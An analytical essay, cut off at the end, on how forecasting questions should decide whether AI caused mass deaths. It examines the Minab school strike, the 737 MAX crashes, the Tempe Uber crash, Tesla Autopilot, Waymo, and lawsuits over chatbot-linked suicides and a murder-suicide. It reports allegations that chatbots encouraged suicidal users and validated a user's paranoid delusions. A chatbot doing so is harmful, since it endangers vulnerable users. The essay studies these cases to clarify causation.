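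The death toll at Minab is far below the threshold of the Manifold market that requires a published finding that AI was "a primary cause" of 1,000 deaths. If the threshold were 100 and a Pentagon report listed old images, bad intelligence and overreliance on AI as the main causes, the market's resolver would still struggle to decide, because the report would name AI only as something that people had misused.

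### The main cause

ScroogeMcDuck's markets require AI to be the main cause. People tend to pick out whatever was abnormal as the cause, but at Minab the answer depends on what "abnormal" means. The AI was abnormal in the statistical sense, since the Iran war was reportedly the first in which the American military used AI at scale to select targets. Outdated records were nothing new. Target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. But the outdated record was abnormal if the word means contrary to how people ought to do their work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, told the newspaper that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

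The second answer seems better. The outdated record would have made the school a target even without Maven, though the missiles might have come at a different time. If the record had been correct, there would have been no reason to hit the school, even with Maven in use. The outdated record and the failure to check it are therefore a better candidate for the main cause, and a resolver who followed ScroogeMcDuck's wording should probably answer No. Someone who believes that the missiles struck during lessons because of Maven's speed could still reasonably disagree.

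### Malfunction and orders

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed. Maven seems to have acted like a car's navigation system with an old map, which may direct the driver onto a bridge that no longer exists even though its software is working perfectly. This suggests that a question about malfunction would resolve No. Metaculus's questions would exclude the strike anyway because they leave out events that humans ordered or that resulted from human negligence.

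Maven lacked a feature it should have had, such as a warning that an image was seven years old (the age that the *New York Times* reported), and that describes the failure better than "malfunction" does. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them, which would mean that Maven met a bad specification. The failure still counts as a malfunction if the term covers any behaviour that operators did not intend, because neither Palantir nor Central Command wanted a system that recommends schools.

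ScroogeMcDuck's markets make an exception for an AI that correctly obeys an authorised order, but the exception fits the Minab case badly. The order to kill went to people, and the only instruction Maven followed was a request to recommend targets. The officers who made that request were surely entitled to make it. The database listed the school as a military site, so Maven obeyed correctly if they had asked for sites listed as military, but not if they had asked for sites that actually were military.

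The strike's legality also matters, because a resolver may think that authority depends on the content of an order. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the State Department rejected the mission's report as not credible. News accounts differ about which crime the mission meant. EconoTimes quotes the wording for an attack directed at a civilian object, while Shalev quotes the wording for an indiscriminate attack, and Jeyaretnam (2026), in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*, also describes the attacks as indiscriminate. If the strike was either crime, such a resolver could say that nobody was authorised to order it.

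### Eterevsky's market, the OECD and California

Under the rules of Oleg Eterevsky's market, 156 deaths would be valued at $1.56 billion, well over the $1 billion threshold. A military strike can count if the operators did not intend it, but whether they intended this one depends on how it is described. The crew intended to hit that building, and the missiles hit it, but as far as the evidence goes, nobody intended to hit a school. Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose", which is true if "that" means hitting a school and false if it means hitting the building.

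The rule makes most sense for a weapon that goes somewhere its operators did not send it. Minab does not count on that reading, because the missiles went where people aimed them. If the rule covers any strike whose victims the operators did not mean to kill, Minab meets it, but so would every strike based on bad intelligence in which AI played some part, and the outcome would depend on the market's other conditions. A strike that people reviewed and approved is not obviously a direct consequence of the AI's recommendation, and the but-for condition depends on q, which is unknown. Claude is advanced enough to count as AI in this market, but a lookup in Maven's database would not be. The market seems more likely to resolve No than Yes.

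The OECD's definition of an AI incident is much easier to satisfy, since the use of an AI system need only lead to harm "directly or indirectly". If Maven recommended the site and the recommendation helped to get it approved, the strike was a serious AI incident. It may also have been an AI disaster in the OECD's sense, because the loss of 120 children and 26 teachers from one school would test the capacity of almost any town to cope. The definition still requires the use of AI to contribute to the harm, so if commanders had already chosen the compound from a list drawn up years earlier, and Maven only displayed it, the strike was not an AI incident.

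The second entry in the OECD's monitor, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), is dated 14 April, almost a month after Albergotti's contrary report and before Bloomberg's sources had described Maven's recommendation. It explains the label by observing that a news article mentions an AI system that "directly contributed" to the strike. A forecasting question that relied on the monitor would therefore have resolved Yes based on an automatic summary of the news, though the summary may turn out to be right.

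The strike falls outside the definition in California's SB 53 whether or not it was lawful. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and an American official would say that the strike was a lawful operation with a tragic mistake in it. The UN mission would call it a crime, but even then the only item on the law's list that comes close is an act by a model that would be murder if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight. One could argue that officers who approve hundreds of targets in a hurry provide no meaningful oversight, but people carried out the attack, not a model.

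### Whether it should count

The best argument for counting Minab as an AI disaster is speed. The database error had existed for years without hurting anybody. It became deadly when the military could turn old records into approved targets faster than people could examine them, and Bloomberg's sources say that staff trusted the results too much. Feldstein adds that when one system does so much to turn intelligence into recommendations, a design flaw can easily have outsized effects. A program that doesn't check the age of records will repeat the mistake for every outdated record in the database, far more than the few files a careless analyst would spoil. Helping organisations act faster on their existing mistakes is one of the more likely ways for AI to kill large numbers of people, and a definition that ignores speed would miss it.

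The case against calling Minab an AI disaster is that people made ordinary mistakes. They misclassified the site, failed to correct the record and approved the target. In 1988, when O'Connor notes there was no AI to speak of, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. More AI might well have saved the children at Minab. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command responded by expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, which suggests that it agrees. If a disaster counts whenever somebody used AI somewhere in the process, nearly every military strike that goes wrong will soon be an AI disaster, and the forecast will mostly measure how many wars there are.

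People have made such mistakes without AI, as on the *Vincennes*, but that doesn't establish that they would have made this one that morning. A better AI check could have prevented the strike, but the system people actually used may still have contributed to it. On the present evidence, Maven was probably a contributing cause but probably not the main one, and the chance that it was a but-for cause is close to even. Someone who accepts these judgments should answer Yes to a question about whether AI contributed to at least 100 deaths, and No to one about whether AI was primarily responsible for them.

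### A weapon that selects its own target

The causal question would be simpler if no person had chosen the target. The best-known possible case involves the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In March 2021, a panel of experts that monitors the UN's arms embargo on Libya reported that in 2020 drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator.

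The panel did not establish that a machine had decided by itself to kill a human being, although many news stories presented the Libyan case as the first time this had happened. It gave no number of people killed by the Kargu-2, identified no victims, and did not show that any particular drone was operating autonomously when it attacked. A weapon that can find its own targets can also fly under an operator's control, and the manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to. The Libyan case therefore does not help resolve a question about 100 deaths. Investigators know the number of deaths at Minab to within about twenty but argue about the cause. The cause in Libya would be fairly clear if the drones had selected their own targets, but nobody has shown that they did, or that anyone died as a result.

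A later version of such a drone, however, might select its own targets, mistake a school for a barracks and kill 156 people. The drone's choice would be a but-for cause, and no officer would have approved the building as a target. The error would be a malfunction in the ordinary sense, and the operators would not have intended the strike on either reading of Eterevsky's rule. ScroogeMcDuck's exception for authorised orders would probably not apply, because a commander who sends a drone to attack soldiers has not ordered it to attack a school. If the drone instead found a real barracks and killed 156 soldiers, as its commander wanted, the exception would exclude those deaths, even though the drone had chosen every victim.

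## Crashes of automated aircraft and cars

At Minab, people chose the target, and much of the evidence about their decision is still secret. Accidents with automated aircraft and cars are easier to study because nobody intends them and official investigators often publish their findings. But investigators mainly want to prevent future accidents, and juries have to divide the blame. Neither has to determine how many deaths AI caused, so a resolver who relies on their conclusions can get a strange answer.

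### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing another 157. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and in each a program called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

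Boeing describes MCAS as a "flight control law" that makes the MAX feel and fly like other 737s. The company designed it to act when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing loses lift if that angle is too steep. The plane had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle during an ordinary climb, MCAS adjusted the tail to lower the nose. The pilots could counter this with a switch, but a few seconds later MCAS would respond to the same false reading and lower the nose again.

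Boeing first focused on the airline's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). Eight days after the first crash, Boeing warned airlines that false sensor data could make the plane lower its nose repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, ordered changes to the flight manual the next day, and airlines kept flying the plane.

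Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, which AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) groups into flawed design, inadequate training and poor maintenance. The investigators criticised the design's reliance on one sensor, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. A repair shop had wrongly calibrated the faulty sensor, which was a replacement, and the crew of the previous flight had the same problem but did not fully record it. The investigators also found that the pilots on the last flight did not manage the many alerts effectively. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, concludes that Boeing was the catalyst but that the accident would not have happened without other factors.

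The Indonesian report's definition of a contributing factor, which World of Aviation (2019) reproduces, comes from international aviation rules. It covers anything whose removal would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This is weaker than but-for causation, since a factor that raised the risk by a tenth would qualify. The report does not rank the nine factors, so forecasters could use it to decide whether AI was a contributing cause (if MCAS counts as AI) but not whether it was a primary cause.

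The Ethiopian investigators came closer to naming a single cause. Their final report, in December 2022, attributed the second crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which they said had made the aircraft "unrecoverable". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* and Airways, it also wanted the report to say that the crew could have recovered the plane by following the procedures in place at the time. When Ethiopia left these comments out, NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

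The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, thought a bird had hit it during take-off. The Ethiopian investigators said they had found no evidence of a bird strike. According to the NTSB, nobody ever found the sensor.

Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state and Boeing is American, so each side had some reason to favor its own account. The French had less at stake, and Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that they shared the American complaint that Ethiopia had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders. Their agreement makes the criticism of the crew harder to dismiss. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died in the second crash, feared that such criticism would make people doubt the primary cause of both accidents, according to AviationPros'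 *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

The dispute over the crew matters less for a resolver than it did for the agencies. Even if the NTSB is right, the pilots' mistake was failing to recover after MCAS lowered the nose, and if it had not done so they would have had nothing to recover from. A later person's carelessness does not normally break the chain of causation. MCAS is therefore a but-for cause under all three accounts, which differ over whether it was the main cause.

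### Whether MCAS was AI, and whether the crashes were one disaster

Public databases treat MCAS as AI. It is the subject of *Incident 3*, one of the first entries in the AI Incident Database. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), a machine-written entry in the monitor that also labelled Minab, classifies MCAS as AI because it makes automated decisions based on sensor data. By that criterion, a thermostat would also be AI, and a faulty boiler control that poisoned a hundred people would be an AI disaster.

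Most legal and forecasting definitions are narrower. According to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, its definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and MCAS was such a system. Eterevsky's Manifold market excludes traditional software bugs. But the distinction can seem arbitrary. Suppose Boeing had trained a neural network to decide when to lower the nose and connected it to the same single sensor. The same design mistake might have killed the same 346 people, and hardly anyone would deny that AI was involved.

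The narrower definition is still better for most questions about AI disasters. Any engineer who read the rules of MCAS could have predicted how it would respond to a false sensor reading, but nobody can predict a trained network's behaviour from its specification in this way, which is largely why people forecast AI disasters separately from other engineering failures. But the question has to say that it excludes systems like MCAS, because a resolver who consulted either database would find MCAS listed as AI.

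If MCAS counts, someone must decide whether to add the deaths from the two crashes together. Each crash killed more than 100 people, enough to meet the lowest threshold, but a threshold of 200 is met only if they are combined. The databases don't resolve this, because the title of Incident 3 refers to "crashes" while its description, which AVID (2023) reproduces, mentions one crash and 189 deaths.

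Under a same-source rule, a practical test is whether a single repair would have prevented all the deaths. Boeing later changed MCAS to protect against false sensor readings. If it had done so before October 2018, both planes would probably have landed safely, even though their sensors may have failed for different reasons. The best argument for separate totals is that the second crash came 132 days after the first, when Boeing and the regulator knew about the danger and still let the plane fly. That decision was a further cause of the 157 later deaths, but it did not introduce a new fault, so it seems better to count the crashes as one disaster with 346 deaths.

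### What the car in Tempe perceived

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system detected with its radar and its lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

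| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Moving along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so the system planned to steer around it |
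| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, but the system held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert to the operator and a plan to slow down gently |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never recognized that she was walking across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

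When the system finally recognised an emergency, it waited one second. Uber had added this pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, which by then made little difference. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed.

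The NTSB's figures suggest that the car could still have stopped in time if it had begun to brake 2.6 seconds before impact. It was then travelling at 44.6 miles an hour (about 20 metres a second) and was roughly 50 metres away. Within the limits that Uber had set on automatic braking, it needed about 42 metres to stop. A system that had tracked Herzberg's movement up to that point could therefore have avoided her without help from the operator. According to Fortune (2019), Uber said its revised software would have started to brake more than four seconds before impact.

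The operator was looking down toward where she had put her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. She had looked there 23 times in the previous three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. Herzberg would probably have lived if either the software had worked properly or the operator had been watching the road, so both failures were but-for causes of her death.

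### Why the probable cause was the operator

In an accident report, the "probable cause" is the investigators' short statement of why the accident happened. For Tempe, the NTSB said that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the automated system. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

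The report lists the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian only among its detailed findings, as a limitation whose risks Uber had not managed, and not as the probable cause or a contributing factor. This makes sense because the system was still under development and everyone expected it to make mistakes, which is why Uber put a person in the car. Given that expectation, the abnormal event was that the person wasn't watching.

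This reasoning would give the same answer for almost any supervised system, no matter how dangerous it is. If one program fails to detect every second pedestrian and another fails to detect one in a million, and each kills somebody while its supervisor is looking at a phone, investigators could blame the supervisor both times. A forecasting question that requires an official finding that AI was the primary cause could therefore resolve No after any number of such deaths.

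The NTSB says that it does not assign fault or blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It would therefore be safer for a question writer to ask whether an official report finds that an automated system failed and that the death would probably not have happened otherwise. The Tempe report contains enough information to answer Yes to that question.

The criminal case is even less useful as evidence about cause. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber and in 2020 charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023, under a plea bargain, the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Endangerment means putting someone at serious risk, so the plea did not require the operator to admit causing the death.

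### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it all the time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of car safety, reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them by cause. Of the 29 fatal crashes:

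- 13, with 14 deaths, involved a Tesla that drove into a vehicle, person or object in front of it;
- 1 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system;
- 4 had too little data for a judgement;
- 4 were the fault of another vehicle;
- 7 were unrelated to the investigation, or Autopilot was not fully engaged.

A resolver who counted every fatal crash that somebody initially blamed on Autopilot would get more than twice as many as one who counted only the main category.

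Even in those 13 crashes, the regulator blamed both the design and the drivers. It had enough data on 109 of the collisions with something in front of the car to estimate when an attentive driver would first have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. But many drivers who crashed had met Tesla's own criteria for paying attention, so those criteria were too weak to ensure safe supervision. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) calls the result "foreseeable driver misuse", meaning inattention, not an attempt to hurt anyone. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings.

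All 14 deaths could count under the draft European guidance because it includes foreseeable misuse, but probably none would count under Metaculus's malfunction questions, which exclude human negligence.

Later crashes are harder for outsiders to classify. In 2026 NHTSA extended an investigation into Full Self-Driving in glare, dust and other poor visibility after finding nine crashes, one of them fatal. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA warns that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) describes two Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and reports that Tesla had redacted the reasons from the public record. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) again reported redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in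 three more fatal crashes*. Such records show that a system was on, but usually not whether the crash would have happened without it.

Sometimes the main evidence is the driver's own account. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a resident, the driver told police that driver assistance had been on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Such a driver has a reason to blame the car. The authorities charged the driver with manslaughter the next month.

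### A third of the fault

Juries in civil cases can divide fault between several parties, which investigators do not do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

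Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury gave Tesla 33% of the responsibility and McGee the rest. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. CBT News breaks this down as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to $243 million.

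Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber's case page lists the appeal as pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

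Suppose that AI systems are involved in 300 deaths like this one, and that in every case a jury gives the AI one third of the fault and a human driver two thirds. There are at least three ways to count them:

- **By contribution**, AI caused 300 deaths, because it was a cause of each.
- **By shares**, AI caused 300 × 1/3 = 100 deaths.
- **By majority fault**, AI caused no deaths, because a human was mostly to blame every time.

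A question with a threshold of 100 deaths resolves Yes by the first method, Yes by the second, which gives exactly 100, and No by the third. If the juries wrote 33%, as the Florida jury did, instead of exactly one third, the second method gives 99 deaths and the question resolves No.

In the hospital example, a third of 300 was also 100, but the fraction was a probability of causation and the 100 was an estimate of excess deaths. In the car crashes, all 300 people might have lived if the AI had worked properly. The 100 here measures blame and does not correspond to any group of people. Another jury with the same evidence could easily have chosen 20% or 45%.

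Shares of fault are a sensible way to divide damages, since the payments have to add up to the total, but deaths don't need to be divided, because two causes can each be necessary for the same death. The majority rule fails when a jury splits the fault equally between the AI, the driver and the authority that designed the road, because none of them has a majority and the rule therefore treats none of them as the cause. Counting a death whenever the AI contributed to it avoids both problems, but the question must then exclude trivial contributions, for example by requiring that the person would probably have lived if the AI had worked as it should.

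### Deaths caused and deaths added on balance

A fleet of driverless cars could be much safer than human drivers and still kill many people if it drives far enough. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has published the most data on this. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

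The figures come from the company, but independent researchers found similar results. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), close to the 82% Waymo reports. The researchers relied on Waymo for the number of miles, and neither comparison covers motorways.

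These data do not yet show how many deaths Waymo prevents. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, there would be only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison. Deaths may also fall by a different percentage from injuries.

Some people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo, but a Waymo's involvement is weak evidence that it caused the death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. Waymo's report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, states that the car had its turn signal on and was yielding to a pedestrian. The rider fell into the road, and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*.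 CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. If these accounts are right, a careful human driver in the Waymo's place would probably not have saved either man.

A fleet therefore has three death totals: deaths in crashes that involve its cars, deaths that its errors cause (gross deaths), and deaths that it adds compared with what would have happened without it (net deaths). Suppose a future fleet drives 100 billion miles a year, about a thirtieth of all driving in the United States. With human drivers, crashes over that distance would kill 1,200 people. Crashes involving the fleet kill 80% fewer, or 240, and its software errors cause 80 of these deaths. In another year, everything is the same except that a faulty update makes the cars ignore red lights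 one evening, which kills 400 more people.

| | Ordinary year | Year of the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in crashes involving the fleet | 240 | 640 |
| Deaths caused by its errors | 80 | 480 |
| Deaths added on balance | −960 | −560 |

The net figure is negative in both years, so a question that used it would resolve No even after the faulty update killed 400 people in one evening. A plane crash is still a disaster even though flying is safer than driving. Using the first row causes the opposite problem, because it passes a threshold of 100 in an ordinary year in which the fleet saved 960 lives.

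A disaster question should count only deaths caused by the AI's errors, and add them together only when they come from the same error. The faulty update's 400 deaths would therefore count as a disaster, while the ordinary year's 80 deaths would not, because they would come from many different mistakes. The creator of the Manifold market on 1,000 deaths takes the opposite approach and would count the scattered crashes of a safer-than-human fleet.

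This rule still gives a debatable answer when a small flaw lasts for years. If the cars are slow to recognise motorcycles at dusk and this kills 20 people a year, the total reaches 100 after five years, but the fleet would have saved thousands of lives in that time. Some people would call that a disaster, and others would call it an ordinary defect in a good product. A question writer can exclude such cases by requiring the deaths to occur within a year, but this would also exclude a flaw that kills people just as slowly in a product that saves nobody.

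Net deaths are the right measure for a different question, which is whether a city should allow the fleet at all. They depend on what the cars replace. If the fleet drives M miles, with f deaths per mile against h for human drivers, and a share s of its miles replaces human driving, then

net deaths = M × (f − s × h)

A fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers saves lives only if more than a fifth of its miles replace human driving. The other miles may come from trips that people would have made by train or not at all, or from driving empty between passengers. Even a small fleet would add crashes if none of its passengers would otherwise have gone by car, so Waymo is wrong to say that its service could increase crashes overall only by increasing total driving by more than 80%. It seems likely that more than a fifth of Waymo's miles replace human driving, since the company compares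 its service to ordinary ride-hailing, but crash rates alone are not enough to establish this.

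## Suicides and killings after conversations with chatbots

When a self-driving car hits somebody, investigators can reconstruct what the software did in the last few seconds and what would have happened if it had braked. A chatbot only produces text. If a person dies by suicide after months of conversation with one, the final act is the person's own, and the risk of suicide may have existed long before the conversations began. Families have sued AI companies over such deaths since 2024, and a few suits concern killings by chatbot users. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of the court records, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of late October 2026.

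### Garcia, Raine and Adams

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Setzer had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and in their last exchange it encouraged him to "come home" to it. Garcia alleged that defects in the app caused his death.

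The company argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the whole suit, that the app was a service and not a product, and that it had no legal duty to the boy. It also compared the case to an unsuccessful 1980s suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by parents who blamed a song for their son's suicide, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

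In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and considered whether they would be legally sufficient. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) points out that such a ruling does not determine whether the allegations are true.

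No court will now rule on causation in this case. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and three days later the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case. Moen reports that the settlement also covered many other claimants and that its terms are not in the court record. A forecasting question that required a court to find that a chatbot caused these deaths would count none of them, however strong the evidence was.

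Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide that April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents.

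In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, for example from a crisis line (in the United States, anyone can call or text 988). It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards.

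These answers bear on different questions. The earlier suicidal thoughts matter for but-for causation, because they raise the chance that he would have died anyway. The warnings are evidence of how the system behaved, but a hundred good replies don't cancel the effect of a few terrible ones. The terms of use may affect who should pay, but they have almost nothing to do with cause, since lacking his parents' consent doesn't make a boy any less affected by what he reads. OpenAI called what happened misuse, but the Raines' account describes a malfunction, because no developer intends a chatbot to encourage a suicide.

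In February 2026, a California judge granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI, although the Raines opposed it. In August, another judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still litigating in December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

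In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In one of the coordinated suits, the executor of Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg that he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate alleges in a separate federal suit that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him.

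In April 2026, the federal judge refused to halt the federal suit while the state suit continued. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide. Two courts may therefore examine the same conversations and disagree. A resolver who relied on their findings could count both deaths, either one, or neither.

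A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument about duty could succeed even if ChatGPT's replies were a but-for cause of the shooting.

States could win their suits against OpenAI by proving that it misled parents, without any court ruling on what caused a death. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

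### Suicide as an intervening act

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free act that breaks the chain of causation, with two main exceptions. One is when the defendant's wrongdoing caused a mental state in which the person could not control the act. The other is when the defendant had a special duty of care, as a jail or psychiatric hospital does. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court declined to extend such a duty to church counsellors who had advised a young man before his suicide. A chatbot looks more like those counsellors than like a hospital, so the case probably helps OpenAI.

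Criminal law is harsher on people who encourage a suicide. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage one, and four of the coordinated suits rely on that law. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend to go through with suicide when he hesitated. The court accepted that words could cause a death even though the victim carried out the act. If a chatbot did what Carter did, it would be odd for a resolver to rule it out as a cause.

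On Hart and Honoré's account, a free and informed choice by the person who carries out the final act breaks the causal chain. A 14-year-old in despair, or a man who believes that his mother is a spy, hardly makes such a choice. If ChatGPT gave Soelberg that belief, it also supplied his motive, which would keep the chain intact. The sicker the person was, the less free the final act was, which strengthens the case that the chatbot caused the death. But severe illness also makes it more likely that the death would have happened without the chatbot.

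The outcome of each case will depend heavily on such facts. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend mainly on causation.

A forecasting question doesn't need the full legal doctrine, because nobody has to pay damages when it resolves. The writer could tell the resolver to ignore the fact that the victim carried out the act, and to ask whether the victim would probably have lived if the chatbot had responded as its developers intended. The resolver would still consider prior illness, because it affects whether the victim would have lived, but wouldn't have to assign blame.

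Existing forecasting questions treat these deaths differently. Oleg Eterevsky's market explicitly counts a chatbot that convinces 100 people to end their lives. Metaculus's malfunction questions might count such deaths too, but a resolver who accepted OpenAI's description of them as misuse would probably exclude them. ScroogeMcDuck's requirement that AI be the main cause is the hardest to meet, because a long history of depression will often look like the more important cause. It would be easier to meet if the person had no such history and the chatbot had introduced the idea of suicide.

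### A million users a week

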